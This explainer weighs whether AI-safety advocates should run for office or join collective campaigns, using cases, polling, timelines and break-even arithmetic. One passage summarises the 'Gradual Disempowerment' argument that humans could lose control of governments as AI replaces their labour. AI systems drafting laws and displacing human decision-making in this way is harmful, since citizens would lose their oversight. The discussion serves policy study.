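Flynn's supporters had pointed to the Biden administration's $65 billion pandemic prevention plan. Congress had funded almost none of it, and no member had made it a priority, so they thought even a less than 1 percent chance of Flynn getting it passed was very valuable. The critic replied that nobody had checked why the plan was stuck. Democrats already held the House and hadn't passed it, most likely because Republicans could block it in the Senate, where Flynn would have had no influence. Forecasters also gave Republicans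 an 87 percent chance of winning the House that November, which they did, so Flynn would have started in the minority. Of the 101 new representatives in the last full Congress before the race, only 14 had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed.

The critic also thought that trying would do harm. Almost all effective altruists lived in districts that only a Democrat could win, and only about 3 percent called themselves right-wing. If the movement ran many candidates, it would become a faction of the Democratic Party. It would then have more trouble recruiting Republicans or working with them, and every rival candidate would have a reason to attack it. A Republican majority might then repeal whatever it had achieved.

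The proposed alternative draws on the economist Robin Hanson's comparison of policy debate to a tug-of-war. Most people pull in one of two directions, and a single left-right scale explains about 85 percent of the variation in congressional votes. Someone who pulls the rope sideways, with a proposal that neither side has a position on, meets little resistance. Effective altruists had money, researchers and no organised enemies, so the critic thought they should try to influence officials already in office. The critic was arguing against having a movement fund many candidates, and explicitly didn't extend the argument to individuals who want to run.

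One reply was that the case for seeking office may be much stronger in other countries. A different reason to run, according to 80,000 Hours, is that many offices attract few good candidates. In 2024, for example, six candidates for the California state assembly had no primary opponent, and fewer than 10 percent of US House members have a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

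A third reply is that staying out of elections no longer keeps AI safety out of party politics, as later events showed. SB 1047 was a fairly modest bill, and no movement of effective altruist candidates backed it, but most of the large AI companies still fought it. In 2022 hardly any Americans named technology as the country's main problem, so people could still work on AI policy without taking a side in a partisan fight. By November 2026 AI was an election issue, and two well-funded networks of super PACs were fighting over it. The critic was probably still right about how little a new member of Congress can do.

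### Party labels and party loyalty

The four candidates linked to AI safety, Flynn, Bores, Wiener and Rutinel, were all Democrats. This is worrying because the cause has needed Republicans, such as Marsha Blackburn in the moratorium fight and Jay Obernolte in the House. Felix De Simone of PauseAI's American branch told Transformer that climate change had become a partisan issue in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

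Voters and officials may also come to associate the cause with its donors. Six months after Flynn's defeat, the cryptocurrency exchange run by his main backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, says that this badly hurt AI safety's reputation, even though the link wasn't a big media story. He adds that senior Trump administration officials watch where AI safety money comes from and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the field's major funders. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also quotes a former Biden official as saying that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

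A politician's own aims can change too. 80,000 Hours calls this value drift and describes it in people who work on campaigns. The longer they spend inside a party, the more its priorities feel like their own, and the more friendships and promotions they would lose by leaving. They may end up working for the party's success even when they could do more good by cooperating with the other side. Office-holders face extra pressure because party leaders and donors ask them to compromise in return for later support. Switching parties is also hard, since someone who has worked for a Republican will struggle to get a job with a Democrat, and vice versa.

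Drift is hard to detect, even for the person it happens to. In April 2026 Bores proposed taxing AI use and shares in frontier AI companies to fund direct payments to the public. The proposal would look the same whether he had concluded that lost jobs were a serious danger or was adding something that Democratic voters would like. Ana could protect herself a little by writing down, before she runs, which votes she would be willing to lose her seat over.

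### Did the spending against Bores deter anyone?

The Leading the Future network's attack on Bores is a test of whether running on AI safety backfires. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, the network seemed to be copying a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, partly to warn other politicians. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores expected the money spent against him to deter other lawmakers from regulating AI.

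The network's attack doesn't seem to have hurt Bores's own chances. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10 percent chance when the network entered the race in November 2025 and 31 percent on the day before the vote. Lasher's chances also rose, from 61 to 68 percent, so Bores gained mainly as other candidates' chances fell. The attack brought him favourable national coverage and prompted donors who care about AI safety to outspend the network.

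The spending's effect on other politicians is harder to observe, because a legislator who drops an AI bill to avoid a fight has no reason to announce it. Some people, such as Wiener, Rutinel and Lori Trahan, went ahead, so the spending evidently didn't silence everyone. But we can't tell from these examples how many bills others decided not to write.

Voters also may not have learned much about AI safety. The network's advertisements criticised Bores for working at the data company Palantir, taking donations from its employees and receiving support from rival super PACs. News reports described his AI law, but many presented the race as a feud between OpenAI's investors and Anthropic. Lasher did the same in his victory speech, when he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". Transformer concluded that AI was not yet a winning issue but that opposing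 the industry might not be catastrophic, which seems fair. The campaign against Bores probably made AI safety better known, but it also encouraged people to see the subject as a quarrel between companies.

### Would a mass movement ask for the right things?

Leicht thinks a popular movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. He argues that people join a movement for a vague idea and a specific demand, and they judge its success by whether it wins that demand. Changing the demand feels like betrayal and often splits the movement. But good AI policy has to keep changing with the technology. He says that if campaigners had built a movement around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around capping training at 10²⁵ computing operations, their demand would be unworkable today.

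Other movements can adjust their demands because they can measure their progress. Road safety campaigners, for example, could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits, using road deaths as their measure. AI safety has no such measure, so Leicht expects a movement to hold on to outdated demands or drift towards more popular complaints about technology companies, jobs and the environment. Politicians could then satisfy it with a law that regulates AI in some way but does little about catastrophic risk.

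Leicht also fears that organising the public would make existing concern look manufactured. A politician who hears from 5,000 worried voters assumes that many more feel the same way, but won't assume so after learning that a funded campaign recruited them. He would prefer narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, as Encode does for young people.

His critics reply that the public will shape AI law whether or not safety advocates take part. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will respond to whichever constituencies organise, and that the concerns of people who avoid politics "will be left out". In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, so safety advocates may need allies to get it onto the agenda. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, describes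 worries about children and data centres as indirect routes to the same goal. Leicht accepts that experts are badly cut off from everyone else and says he has no solution.

The opposition to data centres gives both sides some support, because it got politicians talking about AI but could end with cheaper electricity. Leicht's point about fixed demands also applies to laws. Any law that names a number can go out of date, whoever asked for it, and legislators were still copying President Biden's 2023 computing threshold into bills in 2026.

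Campaigners can also choose demands that will stay relevant as AI changes. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) explains that he joined a San Francisco march in July because of its single request. It asked the head of every major AI company to commit to pausing frontier development if every other major company credibly did the same. That demand doesn't specify a model or an amount of computing, so it will apply equally well to next year's systems. But it may be too hedged to draw a crowd, since an earlier protest in the same campaign attracted a couple of hundred people at most.

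### The Stop AI incident and the attack on Altman's home

Stop AI broke away from PauseAI in 2024, after PauseAI's leaders refused to let Stop AI's founders break the law at protests. In November 2025 one of those founders, Sam Kirchner, fell out with colleagues over the wording for a demonstration. Stop AI later said he had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money. It said his talk of giving up nonviolence made the member fear he might buy a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group withheld the money, expelled him and told the police. When members found his home unlocked and empty on 21 November, they also warned the major AI companies.

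That day OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that someone had called the police about a man making threats near one of the company's buildings, and that a recording of police radio mentioned a suspect who might have bought weapons. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of "active threat activity". Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" at several offices. But City Journal noted that it was unclear whether he was the man near the building, and Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat.

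The lockdown, the expulsion and the disappearance are well documented. The evidence for the assault comes from Stop AI's members, and the evidence for the threat comes from people who called the police. Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, and reporters had not been able to get his account.

PauseAI's American branch condemned the reported threat and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. Its volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent, and organisers turn away protest signs that could suggest violence, such as those showing blood. Stop AI disavowed Kirchner too, but it ended its statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader found this slogan very inappropriate for a day when hundreds of people feared an attack.

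A more serious incident followed on 10 April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire but injuring nobody. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder and other crimes. According to court filings cited in Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), he had written warnings of "impending extinction" from AI. ABC Color's *Joven acusado de intentar matar al director de OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty in May and that his lawyer said he had been having a mental health crisis. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

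Moreno-Gama belonged to neither PauseAI nor Stop AI, but he had used both groups' public forums. He posted 34 messages on PauseAI's forum, none of which explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting after he was told it would.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with those who want to destroy technology. He added that ignoring people's concerns can push some of them to extremes. Transformer points out that climate campaigners have described an existential threat for decades without provoking the violence against oil executives that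 Weiss-Blatt's theory might predict. It also suggests that organising gives angry people something peaceful to do.

Two cases can't settle this, but they show that a few people take claims of imminent extinction as a reason to consider violence, so anyone who leads a campaign on AI needs a plan for dealing with such people. Stop AI's members had worked with Kirchner and could see him changing, but there was much less chance of noticing a change in a stranger on a public forum.

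### Do radical tactics help or hurt moderates?

The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's most extreme members on its moderates. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, who read about invented animal rights and climate groups. When one group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderate group looked reasonable by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics didn't increase support for the moderate group.

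A British study found something similar outside the laboratory. Social Change Lab and its academic partners surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab described another example to Transformer. Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation. The group said it had failed, but more moderate organisations then made progress on policy.

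In experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, however, disruptive protests such as blocking a motorway reduced support for the movement behind them. Omar Wasow's work on the 1960s suggests that violence can shift a national election against the protesters' cause. These findings are compatible with the more encouraging ones if, as Leicht summarises the research, radical tactics damage the people who use them and help moderates only when the public can tell the two apart.

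The public often can't tell AI safety groups apart. After the attack on Altman's home, reporters had to explain that PauseAI and Stop AI were different organisations. The two also share some history, and Leicht thinks AI safety organisations are too closely linked through their funders for outsiders to separate them. Disruptive tactics are therefore riskier for AI safety than they were for home insulation, and violence would probably harm everyone in the field.

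### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most people in a movement oppose a risky action, one person can often take it anyway. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-intentioned people can each act alone but disagree about whether acting would help.

Suppose five campaigners each obtain an AI company's confidential safety report. Leaking it would alert the public but might lead companies to stop sharing such reports with outsiders. On a scale where zero means no effect, the five rate the value of a leak at −5, −3, −2, −1 and +1. The average is −2, and if their errors are independent, that is a better guide than any one opinion. But the fifth campaigner leaks the report, and the other four can't take it back. Whether the report gets leaked depends only on the most optimistic estimate, which is also the most likely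 to be too high.

The danger grows with the number of people who could act. If a plan is harmful and each of five people has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). The table compares this with other ways of deciding, and assumes that people misjudge good plans as often as harmful ones.

| How the five decide | Chance that a harmful plan goes ahead | Chance that a good plan goes ahead |
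|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 67% | 99.97% |
| A majority must agree | 6% | 94% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 33% |
| Any of these rules, if all five make the same mistake | 20% | 80% |

Joining a group that votes therefore gives good protection, as long as its members think independently and accept the result. Requiring everyone to agree is too strict because it would block two out of three good plans. Someone who can't hold a vote can still ask why several well-informed people passed up the same opportunity. A legislator might do this before introducing a bill that other safety advocates have decided to hold back.

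Voting doesn't protect a group whose members share an error, and five people who have read the same essays and trust the same experts may be little better than one. Flynn's campaign may have been an example. Many effective altruists discussed it and gave money, but according to the critic, nobody publicly checked why Congress hadn't funded the pandemic plan. An adviser from outside the group, perhaps a former Senate staffer, might have helped more than another hundred supporters. A vote inside one organisation also doesn't restrain the others. If ten groups can each leak the report, the most optimistic one can leak it even if the other nine vote not to.

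### What if nobody can know whether an action helps?

The philosopher Hilary Greaves raises a deeper doubt, which she calls cluelessness. Every act has effects that continue for centuries, and they may matter far more than the effects anyone can foresee. Sometimes these unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Helping a stranger across the road could delay a driver and change which children are born, but there is no more reason to expect a worse future than a better one.

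Greaves is more troubled by cases where there are specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. One such case is a law requiring outside testing before a company releases an AI model. The testers may find a dangerous fault. But the company may respond by keeping its best models for internal use, which Leicht mentions as an outcome that looks like a victory for safety but could be counterproductive. Those models could then help build more powerful ones while outsiders know less about them. Delaying a release might also give governments time to prepare, or give a less careful rival time to catch up.

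In Ana's case, this could leave even the sign of her estimate in doubt. Her 1 in 400 chance of making AI safer was worth 2.5 in a million. If she can only place the chance that her law backfires by the same amount between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 300, her total lies anywhere between +2.4 and −0.8 in a million, and more arithmetic won't narrow that range.

Some philosophers say she should act on her best guess, because she has to do something. But then her choice depends on a number she can barely defend. Others would let her keep the whole range and call one option better only if it comes out ahead at every point in it. That is more honest about what she knows, but for most important choices, no option would count as better.

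Another answer is to set aside the effects she can't assess and decide based on those she can, such as whether testers would find faults in next year's models. Most people make decisions this way, though it is uncomfortable if the effects she ignores are the largest. She could also look for measures that seem useful in many futures and are easy to reverse, such as a duty to report serious incidents. These measures also have uncertain side effects, but they produce information that would help people correct mistakes.

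Greaves has said she is most sympathetic to choosing work that aims directly at improving the long-run future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. This helps when comparing AI safety with causes whose distant effects are accidental, but less when choosing between AI policies, because people who share that aim disagree about which rules would lower the risk. Staying out of politics also has unknown long-run effects, so cluelessness gives Ana no particular reason to remain a pharmacist.

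## How should a person choose between running and joining?

If Ana decides to act despite these doubts, she still has to choose between running for the state senate and spending the same years in a campaign. She can compare them with four numbers, all about one safeguard, such as a law that makes developers submit new models to outside tests:

- *p* is her chance of winning the seat.
- *s* is how far the chance of getting the safeguard rises if she wins.
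- *l* is how far it rises if she runs and loses, perhaps because the winner takes up her idea.
- *j* is how far it rises if she joins a collective effort instead.

Running is better when:

p × s + (1 − p) × l > j

As long as winning does more for the safeguard than losing, she can rearrange this to find the chance of winning at which the two routes are equally good:

break-even p = (j − l) ÷ (s − l)

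Suppose winning would raise the chance of the safeguard by 5 percentage points, losing by 0.05 and joining by 0.1. Ana's break-even chance of winning is 0.05 ÷ 4.95, or about 1 in 100, and she should run if her odds are better than that. If joining would raise the chance of the safeguard by 0.2 points, she needs about a 1 in 33 chance of winning. These values are invented. Her first calculation assumed that winning would add 10 points, which is halved here because it looked too high compared with the share of AI bills that become law.

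| Rise if she wins (s) | Rise if she joins (j) | Break-even chance of winning, with l at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 points | 0.2 | 1 in 33 |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 point | 0.1 | 1 in 19 |
| 1 point | 0.2 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.5 points | 0.2 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.2 points or less | 0.2 | Joining is at least as good whatever her odds |

A candidate with a 1 in 10 chance should run in the first four rows and join in the last three.

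### The two numbers nobody knows

Ana can estimate *p* from the record of similar candidates and, later, from polls. She has much less evidence for *s* and *j*, which nobody has measured, and her answer depends mostly on them.

The value of *s* depends on who would hold the seat instead of Ana. It is close to zero if her main rival would work as hard for the same bill, but could be several points if nobody else in the senate would write it.

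If *j* is a rise of 0.1 points, a thousand people like Ana could expect to win one safeguard between them. That seems plausible for a part-time volunteer but low for a professional. Suppose the 56 or so full-time advocates counted in 2025 had together raised the chance of SB 53 passing by 30 points. Each would have added just over 0.5 points on average, and if Ana added the same, she would need a 1 in 11 chance of winning to prefer running. The next advocate might add more or less than the average.

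Allowing for harm can change which option is better. Suppose Ana has a 1 in 50 chance of winning. Under the first set of values, running is worth about 0.15 points and joining 0.1. But if a losing campaign would lower the chance of the safeguard by 0.05 points, for instance by giving opponents a reason to organise, running is worth only 0.05 points and she should join. If the collective effort could also backfire, and its net value is only 0.02 points, she should still run.

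She also has to compare running and joining over the same years. Suppose she plans for six years, with a two-year campaign and a four-year term. If she loses, she can spend the last four years in the collective effort. With *j* at 0.2 for the full six years, those four years add about 0.13 points to *l*, and the break-even chance falls from 1 in 33 to about 1 in 290. She therefore gives up much less by running as a long shot if she goes straight back to work on the issue after losing than if she ends up exhausted or in debt.

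### How soon might powerful AI arrive?

Neither route helps if it takes effect only after the important decisions about AI have been made. The newest evidence on timing comes from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. The group spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses its own models to build better ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR attributes most of the increase to AI. Human researchers still control the work. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

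Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, meaning roughly an AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

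In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. These forecasts can move by three years in three months, so they are a weak basis for a fixed ten-year plan.

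Others expect slower progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems can reliably complete grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts of fast progress imply. His evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's, because he had little data from Anthropic and METR studied only Anthropic. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey from spring 2026 expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, though the survey used a demanding definition and came before METR's report.

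| Date | Event or forecast |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher, according to Lifland and colleagues |
| Autumn 2027 | Legislative elections in Virginia, New Jersey, Mississippi and Louisiana |
| First half of 2028 | Presidential primaries |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an AI researcher |
| 7 November 2028 | Elections for president, Congress and most state legislatures |
| January 2029 | Winners of the 2028 elections take office |
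| By August 2029 | British general election |
| 2050 | Median expert forecast in the spring 2026 survey |

### How long each route takes

Unless a seat opens early, someone who decides in December 2026 to run for Congress can't vote on a bill until January 2029. She will then need time to gain influence, because party leaders assign committee seats and debating time partly by seniority. State legislatures are quicker, but still slow compared with the short forecasts. Bores had been in the New York assembly for about two and a half years when the legislature passed his RAISE Act, and Wiener had been a state senator for seven years when he introduced SB 1047.

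Collective efforts can start sooner. 80,000 Hours says a new volunteer can begin work on an election campaign within a few weeks. With rich donors, a whole organisation can grow almost as fast. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million within about five months of launching (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). Winning a law takes longer. Almost 20 months passed between Wiener introducing SB 1047 and Newsom signing SB 53, even though Wiener and his allies had a placeholder for the new bill ready about three months after Newsom vetoed the first. 80,000 Hours credits the speed of the second attempt to the coalition and policy work left over from the first.

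Ana can also account for the chance that the decisions she wants to influence will be made before she can act. Suppose she has a 1 in 25 chance of winning, which makes running worth about 0.25 points, while joining is worth 0.2. She should then run. But if she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the decisions will be over before she takes office, the value of running falls to 0.13. Joining loses less value because she can start at once. If it loses a quarter, it is worth 0.15, and she should join instead.

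80,000 Hours instead recommends electoral work to people who expect powerful AI soon. It argues that elections happen on fixed dates, newcomers can contribute within months, and candidates will still want human advisers when AI does much of the routine campaign work. This is a good argument for working on somebody else's campaign in 2027 or 2028, but a weaker one for running for Congress for the first time, since under the shortest forecasts the superhuman researcher would arrive a year or more before the candidate was sworn in.

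thezvi warns against planning for only one date. A plan that needs more time than 2027 allows is a bad one, he argues, but so is a plan that has nothing to fall back on if AI takes longer. For Ana, that favours steps that would help in 2027 and also improve her chances in a later election.

### The case for acting before the 2028 primaries

Seth Herd argues that the next president could slow AI down. Neither party will have a sitting president running in 2028, and he writes in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* that the time to find or convince candidates is "now through 2027". He accepts that AI probably won't be among voters' top one or two concerns by then, but he thinks it could matter enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire. He also thinks politicians tend to come to believe what they keep saying.

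Richardson (2025) adds in *2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics* that a movement needs practice. Party strategists know who their core supporters are, which messages work and which mistakes their side keeps making. In early 2025, AI safety advocates mostly didn't know these things, and Richardson doubted that they could learn them without running a real campaign. He suggested starting with the 2026 midterms so that a presidential election would not be the first test.

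In those midterms, Miller and colleagues report, Democrats in Texas and Ohio unseated Republicans after campaigning on unease about data centres, and Rutinel made his record on state AI laws central to his campaign. The results offer less guidance on how to win votes by campaigning on loss of control of AI. Opponents also gained experience in the midterms, and Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News.

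One reader replied to Herd that working to elect a good leader in two years is strictly worse than political action now, such as resisting surveillance or lobbying to make companies liable for harm. "Strictly" is too strong, because a volunteer who briefs a presidential candidate's staff in 2027 may also support a bill that year. But the objection holds for anyone who would do nothing until the primaries begin. Herd responds to the worry that campaigning would make AI safety partisan by saying that advocates should focus on persuading conservatives.

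All this matters more for joining than for running. Ana can't become a plausible presidential candidate by 2028, but she could work for one, or ask several the same question at public meetings and publish their answers. An organisation in France rates politicians on animal welfare, but Herd and his readers knew of none that does so for AI safety.

### Will human influence shrink as AI spreads?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a different reason to act early in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Governments respond to citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI does most of this work, governments will need their citizens less and have less reason to respond to them. The paper's main comparison is with states that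 live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and are often less responsive to them.

In this account, elections could continue but lose much of their influence. Politicians might take advice from AI systems on which laws to pass and let those systems draft them, until few people understood the laws well enough to object. Protest would also become less effective if a government could predict unrest and didn't need its own police to cooperate. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors think people can still intervene, but they know of no plausible complete plan for preventing this loss of influence, and they expect limits on AI's role to be mainly stopgaps.

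The argument describes incentives and gives no dates, so Ana can't use it to work out how many years she has. The oil comparison isn't decisive either, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its taxpayers. If the argument is right, though, both *s* and *j* will fall over time, and a year of work in 2027 will be worth more than one in 2037.

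As AI improves, the two routes may weaken at different rates. Workers' leverage depends on being hard to replace, so it could disappear quickly. The superhuman researcher in Lifland's forecast would end most of the leverage that research staff at an AI company now have. A legislator's vote would still have legal force, and 80,000 Hours guesses that legal and institutional structures will keep people at least partly in charge of political decisions for the foreseeable future. Kulveit and his colleagues would answer that a vote can remain legally valid even when the person casting it no longer makes the real decision.

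### Citizenship, money, family and failure

Some people can join a campaign but aren't eligible to run for federal office. A member of the US House must be at least 25 and have been a citizen for seven years, a senator must be at least 30 and have been a citizen for nine years, and only a natural-born citizen can become president. Campaign work doesn't require citizenship, though paid jobs require the right to work in the US. Foreign nationals without permanent residence may volunteer for a US candidate but may not give money.

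Running is expensive. 80,000 Hours warns that even a smaller race can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, most of which a candidate has to raise from other people. Candidates also give up months or years of earnings. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission loosened its rules on federal candidates paying themselves from campaign funds, but limits remain, and some states ban the practice in lower-level races. Many candidates therefore live on savings, another job or a partner's income. Winning may not help much, since the average state legislator earns less than $45,000 a year.

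A political career puts a strain on the candidate's family, who did not choose it. Reporters and opponents may look into the family's lives, and the candidate will be out most evenings and weekends. Ana should ask her husband and children how they feel about her running before she approaches donors, and she should treat real reluctance as a reason not to run. Advocacy is usually more private, though a campaigner who takes on a powerful company may also face personal attacks.

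The two routes also involve different kinds of failure. Some people can bear losing an election in public much better than working as an advocate for ten years without ever learning whether they achieved anything. Candidates should also be careful about which races they enter, because 80,000 Hours says people typically get only a few chances to run before others stop taking them seriously. A hopeless race can therefore use up one of those chances as well as a year of work.

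Candidates who lose have still learned to speak in public and raise money, and they have met volunteers and donors who may help again. Bores lost his primary in June, but on election night in November reporters were still asking him what the results meant for AI. A newcomer who finishes fifth won't get that press attention, but she may have a list of several hundred local supporters, which a campaign on AI could use if the supporters agree.

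All of this belongs in the formula. If Ana hates asking for money, *p* is lower. If she is patient with committees and good at remembering names, *j* is higher. If a defeat would leave her in debt, *l* may be zero or negative.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours has published a guide to each route. The organization exists to move people into careers it considers important and offers advice to readers who want to enter either field, so neither guide is neutral.

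| | Electoral politics | AI safety advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "Recommended" | "Sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit |
| Depth of investigation | Medium | In-depth |
| Getting started | No particular credentials needed | Small job market that favours people with relevant experience |
| Who does well | Adaptable, energetic people who communicate well; candidates also need to like meeting people and tolerate risk | Pragmatic people with thick skins who can predict how an audience will react |
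| Who may struggle | People who need steady pay or predictable work | People who dislike tailoring a message or settling for partial progress |
| Main uncertainty | Whether the candidate wins and can then get anything done | Whether the campaign changed the result |
| Danger to the person's own judgement or cause | Drifting into party loyalty | Harming the cause through poor advocacy |

80,000 Hours gives electoral politics the stronger rating, but bases it on a less thorough investigation. The rating means only that electoral work might be the best option for someone who suits it. That includes working for a candidate, which is a form of joining, so the rating doesn't show that 80,000 Hours thinks Ana should run herself.

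The guides are most useful where they acknowledge drawbacks. 80,000 Hours probably wants readers to find both careers attractive, so its statements that most campaigns lose and that advocates may never reach their goals deserve some weight. Its claim that an enterprising newcomer "has a good chance" of winning deserves less weight. The guide supports this claim with a few uncontested seats in California and gives no success rate for first-time candidates.

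### Campaign and staff jobs

Someone who isn't ready to run, or doesn't know whether they would like politics, can work for a person who already holds or seeks office. Campaigns are a good place to start because they are short of capable staff and promote people quickly. A few good decisions can matter in a close race. In 2017, for example, one race for the lower house of Virginia's legislature ended in a tie, and a random draw decided control of the chamber.

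Sceptics object that elections are zero-sum, so the other side will respond to any improvement in one side's campaign. 80,000 Hours accepts that this may be partly true, but answers that many races are barely contested and that good campaign staff are scarce. The objection is strongest in the few famous races where both sides can hire anyone they like.

Winning politicians often take campaign workers with them into government. *The US AI policy landscape*, a career guide, notes that congressional staff jobs often require only a bachelor's degree and can lead to quick promotion. It therefore suggests these jobs for people who expect the most important decisions about AI to be made within three to five years. The work may have little to do with AI at first, and an intern may spend much of the day answering the phone. But the intern learns how a bill moves through Congress and meets people who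 will later hold senior positions.

The guide also recommends being in place before a "policy window" opens, a short period when a crisis makes new laws possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which left little time to learn the subject first. When Covid-19 arrived, officials turned almost immediately to people who had worked on biosecurity for years. An AI disaster might have the same effect.

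These jobs have drawbacks as a middle course. White House posts are intense, and most require a security clearance that can take more than a year. A congressional staffer is tied to a party, and a civil servant has to carry out policies she may dislike. An assistant to a legislator who doesn't care about AI may have almost no influence on it, however much she learns.

### Choosing an order

Many people can do both, so the useful question is what to do first. Ana could volunteer for a campaign in 2027, join a legislator's staff, organise her own group, and then run for office using the contacts she made. 80,000 Hours considers experience as a staffer the best preparation for advocacy and says it is easier to move from government into advocacy than the reverse.

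Suppose two years on a senator's staff would raise Ana's chance of winning from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20. With *s* at 5 points and *l* at 0.05, running would be worth about 0.3 points instead of 0.15. Waiting is better unless there is a more than 50% chance that the decisions she cares about will be made during those two years. Any good she does as a staffer also counts in favour of waiting.

A 22-year-old has the most to gain from joining first and running later, because an early run would probably fail and might close off other jobs. A 55-year-old surgeon who is well known in her district and whose representative is retiring has less reason to spend two years on someone else's staff first, because the seat might not open again for twenty years.

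### A state legislator

Renee, a hypothetical 41-year-old state representative, has passed two laws on data privacy. A congressional seat that is safe for her party will open in 2028, and she would have to give up her state seat to run. She would face four strong rivals, and she puts her chance of winning at 1 in 5.

If she stays, she would work with a coalition on a state frontier AI bill, which she thinks would raise its chance of passing by 2 percentage points. In Congress she would be one new member among 435, so she guesses that winning would raise the chance of a similar federal law by 1 point and that losing would raise it by 0.05. Running would therefore add 0.24 points to the federal law's chance. She values that law at five times the state one because it would apply throughout the country, so running is worth the equivalent of 1.2 points on the state bill, compared with 2 for staying.

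Federal preemption could change her answer. If she thinks there is an even chance that Congress or the courts will void her state law, staying is worth only 1, and she should run. So she should follow the FRONTIER Act closely and wait to decide until her state's filing deadline is near. In the meantime, she can push her bill in the 2027 session, which is also the best use of her time if the short forecasts are right. If her state seat weren't up for election until 2030, she could probably run for Congress and keep that seat if she lost, which would remove nearly all the risk.

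### A machine-learning engineer

Wen, who is 34 and a US citizen, trains models at a frontier developer. Her colleagues trust her, but she dreads asking strangers for money. She thinks she would have a 1 in 40 chance of winning a seat in her state's assembly. With the standard invented values for *s* and *l*, running is worth about 0.17 points. She puts *j* at 0.2 because few people understand the company's training methods as well as she does.

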